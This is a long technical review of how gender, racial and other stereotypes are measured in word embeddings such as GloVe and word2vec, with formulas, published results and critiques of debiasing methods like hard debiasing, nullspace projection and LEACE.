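The obvious way to measure how much one article contributes to a WEAT score is to delete it, train the embedding again and see how far the score moves. For a newspaper archive, that could take a million training runs. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, found a shortcut for GloVe. At the end of training, each word vector sits where its errors balance. Deleting an article changes some of the counts and upsets the balance slightly, and a formula estimates how far the vector would move to restore it:

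new wᵢ ≈ wᵢ − [ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) cⱼcⱼᵀ ]⁻¹ × Σⱼ ( f(X′ᵢⱼ) e′ᵢⱼ − f(Xᵢⱼ) eᵢⱼ ) cⱼ

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times words i and j occur together, and X′ᵢⱼ is that count with the article removed. The error eᵢⱼ, which GloVe squares in training, is wᵢ·cⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ, and e′ᵢⱼ is the same error computed with X′ᵢⱼ. Like GloVe-V, the formula holds the context vectors and constants fixed, so a program can update each word's vector separately. It only has to update the vectors of the WEAT words that occur in the article before recalculating the score.

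The logarithm makes rare words more sensitive to the deletion of a single article. If "nurse" and "she" co-occur 60 times and one article supplies two of those co-occurrences, deleting it lowers the logarithm of the count by only 0.03. If they co-occur only four times, deleting the same article lowers it by 0.69.

Brunet and colleagues applied the method to 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and to 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. They used the WEAT that compares how close science and arts words are to male and female words. Its effect size was 1.14 for the newspaper and 0.96 for the encyclopedia. To check the estimates, they deleted sets of articles and retrained GloVe five times on what remained. The estimates explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in the retrained scores, although they were too small when a score changed sign.

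| Corpus | Articles deleted | Share of corpus | Change in effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia | 10 | 0.03% | −40% |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 30 | 0.1% | −57% |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 100 | 0.3% | −147% |
| *New York Times* | 1,000 | 0.07% | the stereotype reverses |

A fall of more than 100 percent means that science words ended up closer to the female words than arts words did. Deleting 10,000 *New York Times* articles at random had no significant effect. When Brunet and colleagues deleted the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, the bias in word2vec also fell, from an effect size of 1.35 to 0.11.

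Most of the influential articles affected the stereotype in ways that make sense. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of almost exclusively male scientists elected to the Academy of Sciences strengthened it. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. No single *New York Times* article changed the score by much more than half a percent.

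The method picks the articles whose removal best offsets everything left in the corpus, so the reversal doesn't show that the stereotype came from 1,000 articles and that the other 1.4 million were neutral. The method also exploits the rarest test words. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", and word frequency explained 83 percent of the variation in how far the test words moved. Each set has only eight words, so moving one or two can shift the average. The reversal is therefore partly evidence that WEAT scores are fragile.

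### Edited news, web pages and tweets

In the available scores, vectors trained on news show about as much gender bias as vectors trained on web pages. Bolukbasi and colleagues had thought one might hope for little gender bias in the Google News vectors, since professional journalists wrote much of the text. On the science test, GloVe scored 1.14 when trained on the *New York Times*, close to the 1.24 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found for GloVe trained on web pages. On the career test, the Google News vectors scored 1.89 and the web vectors 1.81.

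Neither comparison isolates the effect of using news rather than web text. The web corpus in the first is about 860 times the size of the newspaper archive, and the second also compares two algorithms, word2vec and GloVe. A proper test would train one algorithm on equal amounts of news and web text, but nobody seems to have published one. Editing may still change the kind of harm, since an editor would delete a slur but print a crime report. Swinger and colleagues found names linked to slurs in the web-trained fastText vectors, but to phrases from crime and immigration reports in the Google News vectors.

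Unedited text doesn't always produce more biased vectors either. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, compared GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, Common Crawl and tweets. The career test gave effect sizes of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.2, in that order, and the three tests on African American names gave 1.2 to 1.4, 1.4 to 1.6 and 1.1 to 1.2. On the mathematics test, the vectors trained on tweets showed no stereotype (−0.2). Lauscher and Glavaš were surprised that tweets looked less biased than Wikipedia.

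The order depends on the measure, however. The test on young and old people's names found no significant effect in the tweets, but Díaz and colleagues, using sentiment tools, found the largest age gap in the Twitter files. A low score can also mean that an embedding has learned few associations of any kind. In Brunet and colleagues' Simple English Wikipedia vectors, musical instruments were hardly closer than weapons to pleasant words, scoring 0.11, against 1.32 in the newspaper. Writers of simple English presumably also prefer instruments to weapons, so the likely reason is that 17 million words are too few to establish the association.

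### Regions and languages

If embeddings pick up the attitudes of the people who wrote the text, text from different places should give different scores. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained separate word2vec models on English-language tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. They projected themed word lists onto a gender direction and compared the results with official statistics. In states where words like "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more female, women earned less relative to men, and the word scores explained 51 percent of the variation in the pay gap. Across countries, a female lean in words about government explained 28 percent of the variation in an index of women's political power.

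These figures are probably too high, because the team compared many lists with many statistics and used a fifth of the countries to choose which words to keep, then included those countries in the final calculation. Four lists of random words never explained more than 9 percent for any international statistic, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the best results. The amount of text is a bigger concern, since it ranged from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to a cap of 10 million. Van Loon and colleagues found that name frequency accounted for a similar regional link between tweets and racial attitudes, but Friedman and colleagues report no check for word frequency.

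Lewis and Lupyan compared languages and also tested their approach within English. They measured the associations from 31 Implicit Association Tests (IATs), on subjects such as "money and love" and "urban and rural", in British and American text. Where the association was stronger in the American text, it tended to be stronger in American participants too. The correlation was modest, at 0.3, but the team had registered the prediction in advance, and using one language avoids translation problems.

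The choice of text considerably affected comparisons between languages. For 4,671 English words, gender scores from Wikipedia and from film and television subtitles had a correlation of 0.71. When Lewis and Lupyan ranked whole languages by how strongly they link men with careers, the correlation between the two sources was lower, at 0.51. The subtitle scores correlated negatively with the share of women among science and engineering graduates (−0.55), but the Wikipedia scores did not correlate significantly with it (−0.19).

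Grammar and vocabulary also contribute. Languages with more separate job titles for women and men had more strongly gendered job words in the Wikipedia vectors, with a correlation of 0.77. This is nearly automatic, since a word like "waitress" appears almost entirely in female contexts. The correlation between separate job titles and the broader association of men with careers was only 0.18 and not statistically significant, so a language can have very gendered job words without an especially strong career stereotype.

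The evidence on grammatical gender is mixed. Lewis and Lupyan found no difference in IAT scores between speakers of languages with and without it. But a study described in The Psychologist found more gender prejudice in text from gendered languages, even after controlling for measures such as the Global Gender Gap index.

Lauscher and Glavaš translated WEATs for fastText vectors trained on Wikipedias in seven languages, and their results show how fragile comparisons between languages are. Turkish had the strongest stereotype of the seven on science (1.72) but a reversed one on mathematics (−0.88). Real attitudes are unlikely to differ so much between the two subjects, so word choice or noise probably explains much of the Turkish result. It could also explain why German scored low on both, which Lauscher and Glavaš took as a sign that German text is less biased. Their career test also kept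 English first names such as "Paul" and "Lisa" in every language, so Turkish's high score (1.85) reflects how Turkish Wikipedia writes about people with English names.

### Vectors compared with surveyed beliefs

In Garg and colleagues' data, gender scores followed the stereotypes people reported in surveys more closely than actual employment. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, extended the comparison to 17 kinds of belief. They asked 247 American crowd workers about 57 identities, such as "nurse", "thug" and "senator". The workers rated how good, powerful, active, old and female each kind of person is, estimated what percentage belong to each of five ethnic groups, and rated how strongly the word brings to mind institutions such as medicine or the family.

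Joseph and Morgan then tried to recover the survey answers from 12 public embeddings, including the Google News vectors and the GloVe and fastText files. They combined these with several word lists and scoring formulas, and also used three older surveys. The average correlation between vectors and survey answers was 0.32. The choice of formula made little difference, but a poor choice of embedding could lower the correlation by up to 0.35. Nine of the 12 embeddings gave the highest correlation for at least one kind of belief.

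How well the embeddings matched people's answers depended most on which belief Joseph and Morgan tried to measure. The match was good for gender but poor for age and race, mainly because answers on gender varied so much between identities. Respondents see mothers as female and fathers as male, but they gave more similar answers about the ethnic make-up of most groups. The more the average answers varied between identities, the better the embeddings matched them, with a correlation of 0.91. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of identities with strong racial associations and weak gender ones might reverse the result. The poor match for race therefore doesn't mean that embeddings contain few racial stereotypes.

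They also checked individual beliefs by asking whether the vectors put two identities in the same order as the survey did. The orders matched 74.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best combination of file, word list and formula for each kind of belief. Accuracy was almost perfect for extreme beliefs. Respondents estimated that 47 percent of criminals and 42 percent of thugs are Black, the highest figures for any identity, and the vectors ranked both words correctly. Embeddings thus reproduce some of the most damaging racial beliefs most accurately, even though on average they match the survey poorly on race.

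### The same text with different algorithms

To isolate the algorithm, researchers have to keep the text the same. Lauscher and Glavaš trained word2vec (the continuous bag-of-words version), GloVe and fastText on English Wikipedia and ran the standard WEATs:

| Comparison | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
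| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 0.39 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness (three tests) | −0.36 to −0.28 | 1.16 to 1.40 | −0.18 to −0.09 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasantness | 0.09 | 1.17 | −0.61 |

The career and mathematics stereotypes hardly depend on the algorithm, but the science stereotype is weak and not statistically significant in word2vec. The racial and age associations are statistically significant only in GloVe.

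Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText resists bias because it also learns from spelling. That can't be the whole explanation, because word2vec doesn't use spelling and shows the same lack of effect. Word frequency is a more likely cause. Names like "Jamel" are probably rare in Wikipedia, and Valentini and colleagues found that changing a word's frequency distorts GloVe's scores more than word2vec's or fastText's. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found large effects in the Google News vectors, so word2vec can learn the racial association from other text. Text and algorithm interact here, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed percentage of the bias.

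Other comparisons on the same text also find that the algorithm changes the size of a pattern more than its direction. Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison between threat words and the pay gap with four algorithms. The direction was always the same, but the explained variation ranged from 30 percent with GloVe to 61 percent with skip-gram. Effect sizes also vary for a harmless association involving flowers and insects. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) reports values from three training runs of 0.79 to 0.93 for word2vec, 1.15 to 1.17 for fastText and 1.25 to 1.37 for GloVe.

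### RIPA: comparing the vectors with the text

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, asked whether training adds gender to a word beyond what its neighbours in the text would justify. Cosine scores are awkward for this purpose because they have no direct equivalent in word counts. The team therefore proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA):

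RIPA(w) = w·b

Here b is a gender direction calculated in the same way as Bolukbasi and colleagues', and the only difference from their projection is that RIPA doesn't divide by the length of w. This keeps the link with the counts. For skip-gram and a single pair of words x and y, if the vectors reproduce the PMI table perfectly, then

RIPA(w) = log [ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ] / √( α − PMI(x, y) − log p(x, y) )

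The top compares how often w appears near x and near y, after adjusting for how common x and y are. The bottom is the distance between the vectors of x and y, estimated from counts, and α is a constant that the team set to −1. (They also assume that word and context vectors have the same scale.)

In the invented corpus from earlier, "nurse" is six times as likely near "she" as near "he", so the numerator is log 6, or 1.79. Suppose that "she" and "he" appear together in 800 of the million pairs, as often as expected by chance. Their PMI is then 0, log p(x, y) is −7.13, and the denominator is √6.13, or 2.48. The RIPA expected from the counts is therefore 0.72 for "nurse". If the trained vector scores higher, training has amplified the association.

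Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and averaged the predicted and actual scores over ten gender pairs. The table gives the average size of the association, ignoring its direction.

| Words | Number | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Random other words, such as "speed" | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

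Training left the gender association of ordinary words about the same as in the text, but nearly doubled it for stereotyped words. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.19 in the text to 1.05 in the vectors. "Architect" switched from slightly female in the text (0.06) to male in the vectors (0.16). Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order association. Every neighbouring word that "nurse" shares with "she" strengthens its female association in the vectors, while the prediction from the text counts only direct co-occurrences with the ten gendered word pairs.

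The contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact amounts. The formula assumes vectors without error, but vectors of ordinary length contain some, and the team chose α to make the formula fit. However, the same assumptions apply to the random words, which showed no amplification. The choice of words is a bigger problem. The stereotyped and definitional words came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of analogies. A program had picked those words because they were strongly gendered in another embedding, and words chosen this way tend to look more gendered in vectors than in counts.

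Whether amplification through shared neighbours comes from the algorithm is also debatable, because the neighbours are in the text too. When Brunet and colleagues ran WEATs on 2,000 random sets of words from the *New York Times*, scores from a plain PMI table that included these neighbours explained 73 percent of the variation in GloVe's scores. Most of the pattern is therefore in the text, and training combines scattered evidence for it into one vector.

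### How word choice can steer WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that WEAT overestimates bias, for two reasons. The first is that cosine divides by the lengths of the attribute vectors, and frequent words have longer vectors. Suppose a neutral word whose vector has length 1 has a dot product of 2 with both "masculine" and "feminine", whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. Its cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so WEAT reports a male association that isn't in the co-occurrence counts. Matched words such as "man" and "woman" have roughly similar frequencies in most corpora, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

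The second reason is that the effect size can be large whatever the words mean. With one word in each target set, the standard deviation is always half the gap, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. Someone can then choose attribute words to get the preferred answer:

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 2.0 | "door" is more male |
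| door, curtain | woman, man | 2.0 | "door" is more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 2.0 | "dog" is more male |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 2.0 | "dog" is more female |

WEAT gives a p-value of 0 for all four results, but counting the observed split would raise it to 0.5. Published tests use at least eight words in most sets, which makes them much harder to manipulate through word choice. The examples therefore don't discredit an effect size of 1.8 from a standard list, but they support Antoniak and Mimno's advice to repeat every measurement with other word lists.

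RIPA needs words in natural pairs, which exist for gender but not for pleasantness or for ethnic groups' names. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect it to give similar results for any pairs that form good analogies, but *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* warns that the choice of pairs can change the scores significantly. RIPA also has no significance test, because the vectors alone don't show how many co-occurrences a score is based on. Among the formulas Joseph and Morgan compared, RIPA matched people's beliefs only marginally better than the others.

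### Ranking the published files

Someone choosing a file to download might simply want to know which is least biased. Sesari, Hort and Sarro (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, compared 15 public embeddings made with word2vec, GloVe and fastText. They used four measures:

- WEAT;
- DirectBias, the average size of neutral words' projections on the gender direction;
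- SemBias, which checks whether the difference between "she" and "he" best matches a definitional pair, a stereotyped pair or an unrelated pair;
- the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), which checks whether neutral words rank in the same order by closeness to male words as by closeness to female words.

FastText was the least biased in eight of 12 cases, and shorter vectors were more biased.

The ranking can't show that the fastText algorithm is fairer, because each developer trained on different text. Even the GloVe and fastText files in Rozado's list that were trained on Common Crawl used different amounts of its text. When Lauscher and Glavaš kept the text the same, fastText had the highest bias scores of the three algorithms on the career and mathematics tests. Switching to fastText may therefore not help a developer avoid gender stereotypes.

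The finding about short vectors may be partly geometric. Random vectors with 300 numbers have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, and those with 50 numbers about 0.11. DirectBias averages absolute cosines, so it will tend to rise as vectors get shorter even if the stereotypes stay the same. Researchers could compare lengths fairly using Stanford's GloVe vectors, which come in several lengths trained on the same text, but they would first need to subtract the baseline for random vectors.

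A low score on one bias is also weak evidence of a low score on others. Joseph and Morgan mention NumberBatch, an embedding that combines word vectors with a database of common knowledge. Other researchers had found it the least gender-biased of the embeddings they tested, but it was the only one that consistently matched people's beliefs about age.

### The 2024 GloVe files

Nobody seems to have published a bias test of the GloVe vectors that Stanford released in 2025. Researchers still use the old ones. For example, Ono and colleagues chose the 2014 Wikipedia and newswire file for their August 2026 WEAT study.

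The new Wikipedia and newswire vectors very probably contain the familiar gender stereotypes. They come from the same algorithm, and about three-quarters of their text is newswire from 1994 to 2010. Carlson and colleagues found that the old and new 300-dimensional versions score 71.7 and 71.8 percent on one standard set of analogies, so the general structure of the vectors has changed little. Researchers have found the link between women and family in every corpus they have checked for it, including tweets and film subtitles.

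The strength of the stereotypes is harder to predict, because Wikipedia's newer articles may describe women differently. Associations with names are even less certain. The new vocabulary includes any word that occurs at least 20 times, so it should cover more rare names, but their vectors are trained on very little text. The vectors trained on web pages, Reddit and books differ more from the earlier ones. The results for tweets are a reason not to assume that text from social media must be worse.

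The 2014 and 2024 versions of GloVe are both free to download, and running the standard Word Embedding Association Tests (WEATs) on them would take minutes. The comparison would be cleaner than most in this field because the algorithm and vector length would be the same. It still wouldn't isolate changes in how people write, because the mix of sources differs and the 2014 preprocessing is too poorly documented to repeat exactly.

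## Attempts to remove the associations

Debiasing means changing an embedding, or its training, to reduce a chosen measure of bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the best-known method, hard debiasing, in their 2016 paper on gender stereotypes in the Google News vectors. It gives "nurse" and most other words a gender score of exactly zero, and it works on trained vectors without retraining them. However, a word with a score of zero can still carry a gender stereotype.

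### Hard debiasing

The method starts from the gender direction g, the arrow of length 1 that best fits differences such as "she" minus "he". It then changes the vectors in two steps. Neutralising removes the part of a word vector w that lies along g and stretches the rest back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w·g)g) / |w − (w·g)g|

Every word that isn't gendered by definition goes through this step. Pairs that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", go through equalising instead. The program averages the two vectors, removes the average's component along g to get a shared vector ν, and places the two words at equal distances on either side of it:

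new grandmother = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × g

new grandfather = ν − √(1 − |ν|²) × g

The square root gives both word vectors a length of 1. The two-dimensional example below uses invented figures. The first number of each vector is its position along g, and positive numbers are on the female side.

| | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
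| grandmother | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.63, 0.78) |
| grandfather | (−0.80, 0.60) | (−0.80, 0.60) | (−0.63, 0.78) |
| Cosine of "babysit" with "grandmother" | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Cosine of "babysit" with "grandfather" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Neutralising alone doesn't make "babysit" equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because "grandmother" has a larger second number, which is unrelated to the gender direction. Equalising removes that difference too. The real Google News vectors have the same problem. In them, "babysit" is closer to the female word in most pairs, but the gap is unusually wide for "grandmother" and "grandfather".

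Equalising a pair of words can remove real differences in their meaning. For example, "grandfather" is also a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a regulation, and "grandmother" has no such sense. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that equalised vectors no longer capture this difference.

Someone also has to decide which words are gendered by definition, and cases like "beard" and "rabbi" are debatable. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 words from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more, which gave 6,449 in the full vocabulary of 3 million. The classifier's F-score, which is 1 when it finds every gendered word and picks no others, was 0.63. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, add that the classifier relies on the same biased vectors that the method is supposed to correct.

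Hard debiasing worked by its own measures. The share of the 150 generated analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 percent, while scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy hardly changed. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "physician"; "doctor" was still excluded by the rule against repeating input words. Among the top five occupations at the softball end of the line between football and softball, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress", but "bookkeeper" remained.

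Soft debiasing is a compromise for uses in which equalising would destroy too many distinctions. It searches for one transformation of the whole space that minimises

(change in the dot products between words)² + λ × (what remains of neutral words along g)²

where each term is a sum over many words. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising, and a small one keeps the vectors closer to the original. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2 and found that soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than the hard version.

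### GN-GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that hard debiasing relies on an error-prone word classifier and deletes information that fields such as medicine need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that keep gender information but confine it to the last number, which users can drop. Training minimises

J = J_G + 0.8 × J_D + 0.8 × J_E

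J_G is GloVe's usual objective. J_D falls as the last numbers in the vectors for words like "waiter" and "waitress" move apart. J_E is the sum of (g·w)² over the neutral words, where w is a word's vector without its last number, so J_E falls as the gender component of w shrinks.

In vectors trained on Wikipedia text, the average size of occupation words' projections onto the gender direction was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. On SemBias, which tests which word pair best matches "she" and "he", the definitional pair was the best match 97.7 percent of the time with GN-GloVe, 84.1 percent with hard-debiased vectors and 80.2 percent with ordinary ones. GN-GloVe's accuracy on a standard analogy test was about two percentage points lower than ordinary GloVe's.

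GN-GloVe can't correct embeddings that have already been trained, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out. The paper also describes balancing the corpus by automatically swapping words such as "he" and "she" or "mother" and "father", which requires retraining too. Neither approach is available to someone who wants to correct the Google News vectors, because their training text isn't public.

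### Several racial or religious groups

Hard debiasing can handle more than two groups, because Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their formulas for sets of words and for more than one direction. A set for religion might contain "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". These three vectors can differ from their average in two independent directions, so the program removes at least two directions from the neutral words. Equalising then gives all three words the same ν, so a neutral word such as "greedy" has the same cosine with each of them. Manzini and colleagues, who found religious stereotypes in vectors trained on Reddit, extended hard debiasing to several groups while keeping its core method.

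The word lists are harder to draw up for religion and race than for gender. "Rosary" clearly belongs to one religion and "greedy" to none, but "martyr" and "veil" could be classed as either religion-specific or neutral. For race, equalising "black" and "white" would also affect their meanings as colours, and "coal" would end up as close to "white" as to "black".

### What Gonen and Goldberg found

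Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the published hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe. They left out words that are gendered by definition, labelled the rest as male or female by their projections onto the gender direction before debiasing, and checked whether the debiased vectors still revealed the labels.

For the clustering test, they used k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance alone, to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters. For the classifier test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had leaned male before debiasing, and correlated this count with the word's own original gender score.

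| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers former gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three WEATs on gender. They used first names in all three, since debiasing already deals with words like "he" and "girl". Men's names were still associated with careers, mathematics and science, and the results were statistically significant in both sets of vectors. The weakest result was for science in the hard-debiased vectors (p = 0.047). The paper gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much debiasing weakened the associations.

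The bias survives because removing one direction out of 300 leaves most distances between neutral words almost unchanged. If w and v have length 1, their cosine after neutralising is

(w·v − (w·g)(v·g)) / √( (1 − (w·g)²) (1 − (v·g)²) )

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60 with each other, and cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 with g. Removing the g component from both vectors changes their cosine to 0.525/0.924, or 0.57. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but its neighbours are still "receptionist", "caregiver" and other words that used to lean the same way. Weaker similarities can change much more. With the same gender scores, a cosine of 0.10 would fall to 0.03, which is why the link between "receptionist" and "softball" weakened so much while the clusters largely survived.

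Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They worry less about "he" and "she" than about programs whose input contains no explicit gender words. A résumé classifier trained on past hiring decisions could learn to give higher scores to a few male-leaning words, and then to other words with similar vectors.

How serious the remaining pattern is depends on what debiasing should achieve. The most gendered words in the Google News vectors include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the male side. Sports words belong together regardless of who plays the sport, and Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept such topics intact. Lowering the clustering result to 50 percent would break up these topics, so it isn't a sensible target. The tests don't distinguish these harmless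 groupings from the grouping of "nurse" with "receptionist". They do show that setting a word's value on the gender direction to zero does little to stop a program from learning the associations from the rest of the vector.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a team that included both Gonen and Goldberg, let a program find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, which separates male-leaning from female-leaning words with a flat boundary. If u is the direction the classifier relies on, scaled to length 1, the program removes it from every word:

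new w = w − (w·u)u

It then trains another classifier on what is left and removes that direction too, continuing until no linear classifier can do better than guessing.

On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 100 to 49.3 percent. The male and female clusters also disappeared, and the results of the three WEATs with first names were no longer significant. On one test of word similarity, the vectors' correlation with human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Removing the ten directions learned in the first ten rounds lowered the classifier's accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten directions based on pairs like "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7 percent.

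Some of the bias remained. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy. Among professions, the correlation between a word's former gender score and its neighbours' former scores fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "chemist" might still count as male on this measure only because words for other sciences once leaned male.

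Removing 35 directions may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing only the difference between the two groups' average vectors is about as effective at stopping linear classifiers from separating the groups, and changes words' neighbours less. Repeated removal still gave better WEAT results.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages matter. A linear predictor can't improve on a constant guess if the groups have the same average vector, and it can if their averages differ. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

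new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average of all x)

W rescales the vectors so they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The paper applied the method to gender in the language model BERT rather than in a static embedding, but the proof holds for any set of vectors.

Female-leaning and male-leaning words can still be told apart when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose that on some dimension half the female-leaning words have the value 1 and half have 3, while all the male-leaning words have 2. Both averages are 2, so a linear classifier fitted in the usual way gives every word the same score. But a rule that labels words close to 2 as male-leaning makes no mistakes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) targets such differences by using neural networks instead of linear classifiers to find what to remove.

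Adversarial debiasing trains the embedding against a second network that tries to predict each word's gender score. Gonen and Goldberg expected it to fail as the earlier methods had. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) found that it reduced the accuracy of clustering words by gender from 99.4 to 66 percent, while a version of hard debiasing reduced it only to 88.9 percent. But the corpus was a single short book, *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words. Kenna also didn't test whether the vectors were still useful, and badly damaged vectors would be hard to sort by gender too.

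### The cost in accuracy

Removing gender from word embeddings can make a program less accurate if it needs information that overlaps with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts which of 28 professions each person has. When the input was fastText vectors, removing gender took 150 rounds and lowered accuracy from 78.1 to 73.0 percent, but it roughly halved the gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions. When the input was plain word counts, removing gender raised accuracy slightly.

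Removing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute is more closely correlated with what the program predicts. In another experiment, the same team tried to remove race from a program that labels tweets as happy or sad. They chose the tweets so that 80 percent of the happy ones and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African American English. Accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. When African American English made up the same share of happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell by only one point.

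*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose 80 percent of the women in a set of biographies are nurses and 20 percent are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men. A program gives each person a linear score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, for both women and men. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2, so the score reveals something about gender. To make these two averages equal, a debiasing method must either erase the difference between nurses and surgeons or give women and men in the same job different average scores. If it does the second, the score reveals something about gender to anyone who knows the person's job.

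He and colleagues tested their theory on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the hidden trait among images with the same label. They propose equalising the averages separately within each label, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on the X-rays. For the biographies, this would stop the vectors from revealing gender among nurses or among surgeons, but being a nurse would still suggest that someone is a woman.

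### Tests on common embeddings in 2025 and 2026

Dwyer and colleagues tested hard debiasing on six common embeddings for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, which was interested in uses such as customer-service chatbots. Three of the embeddings were static: GloVe 6B, the Google News vectors and a set distributed with the language software spaCy. The other three came from the language models BERT, SBERT and GPT-2. The researchers debiased each embedding for gender, then for age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background.

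They then tested each embedding on the same 95 analogy questions before and after debiasing. For example, GloVe completed "able is to finance as disabled is to …" with "welfare". The table shows how many answers they judged biased across all six embeddings.

| Trait | Biased answers before debiasing | Biased answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 28 | 78 | +50 |
| Socioeconomic background | 19 | 54 | +35 |
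| Ethnicity | 10 | 32 | +22 |
| Region | 8 | 17 | +9 |
| Age | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| Gender | 15 | 14 | −1 |

Answers that made no sense also became more common, and after debiasing they were the majority in every embedding except SBERT.

Hard debiasing probably distorted the test that produced these very poor results. Neutralising removes the component along a trait's direction from most words, and the main exceptions are the words that researchers used to define the trait. Subtracting "rich" and adding "poor" moves a vector along that direction, so the answer is likely to be one of the defining words whatever the question. With the debiased spaCy vectors, the answer to 10 of the 15 questions about rich and poor was "unemployed", one of the defining words. With GPT-2's vectors, the answer to every question about men and women was "uncle", also a defining word.

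The directions were also poor. The pairs for ethnicity included "brown" and "white" as well as "developing" and "developed", which differ in much more than ethnicity. In models other than GPT-2, no direction accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation among its defining pairs.

Removing the trait directions one at a time can also change a word's score on a direction that was already removed. Suppose a word scores 0 on the gender direction and 0.4 on the class direction, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.3. Removing the class component changes the word's gender score to −0.12. Removing all six directions together avoids this.

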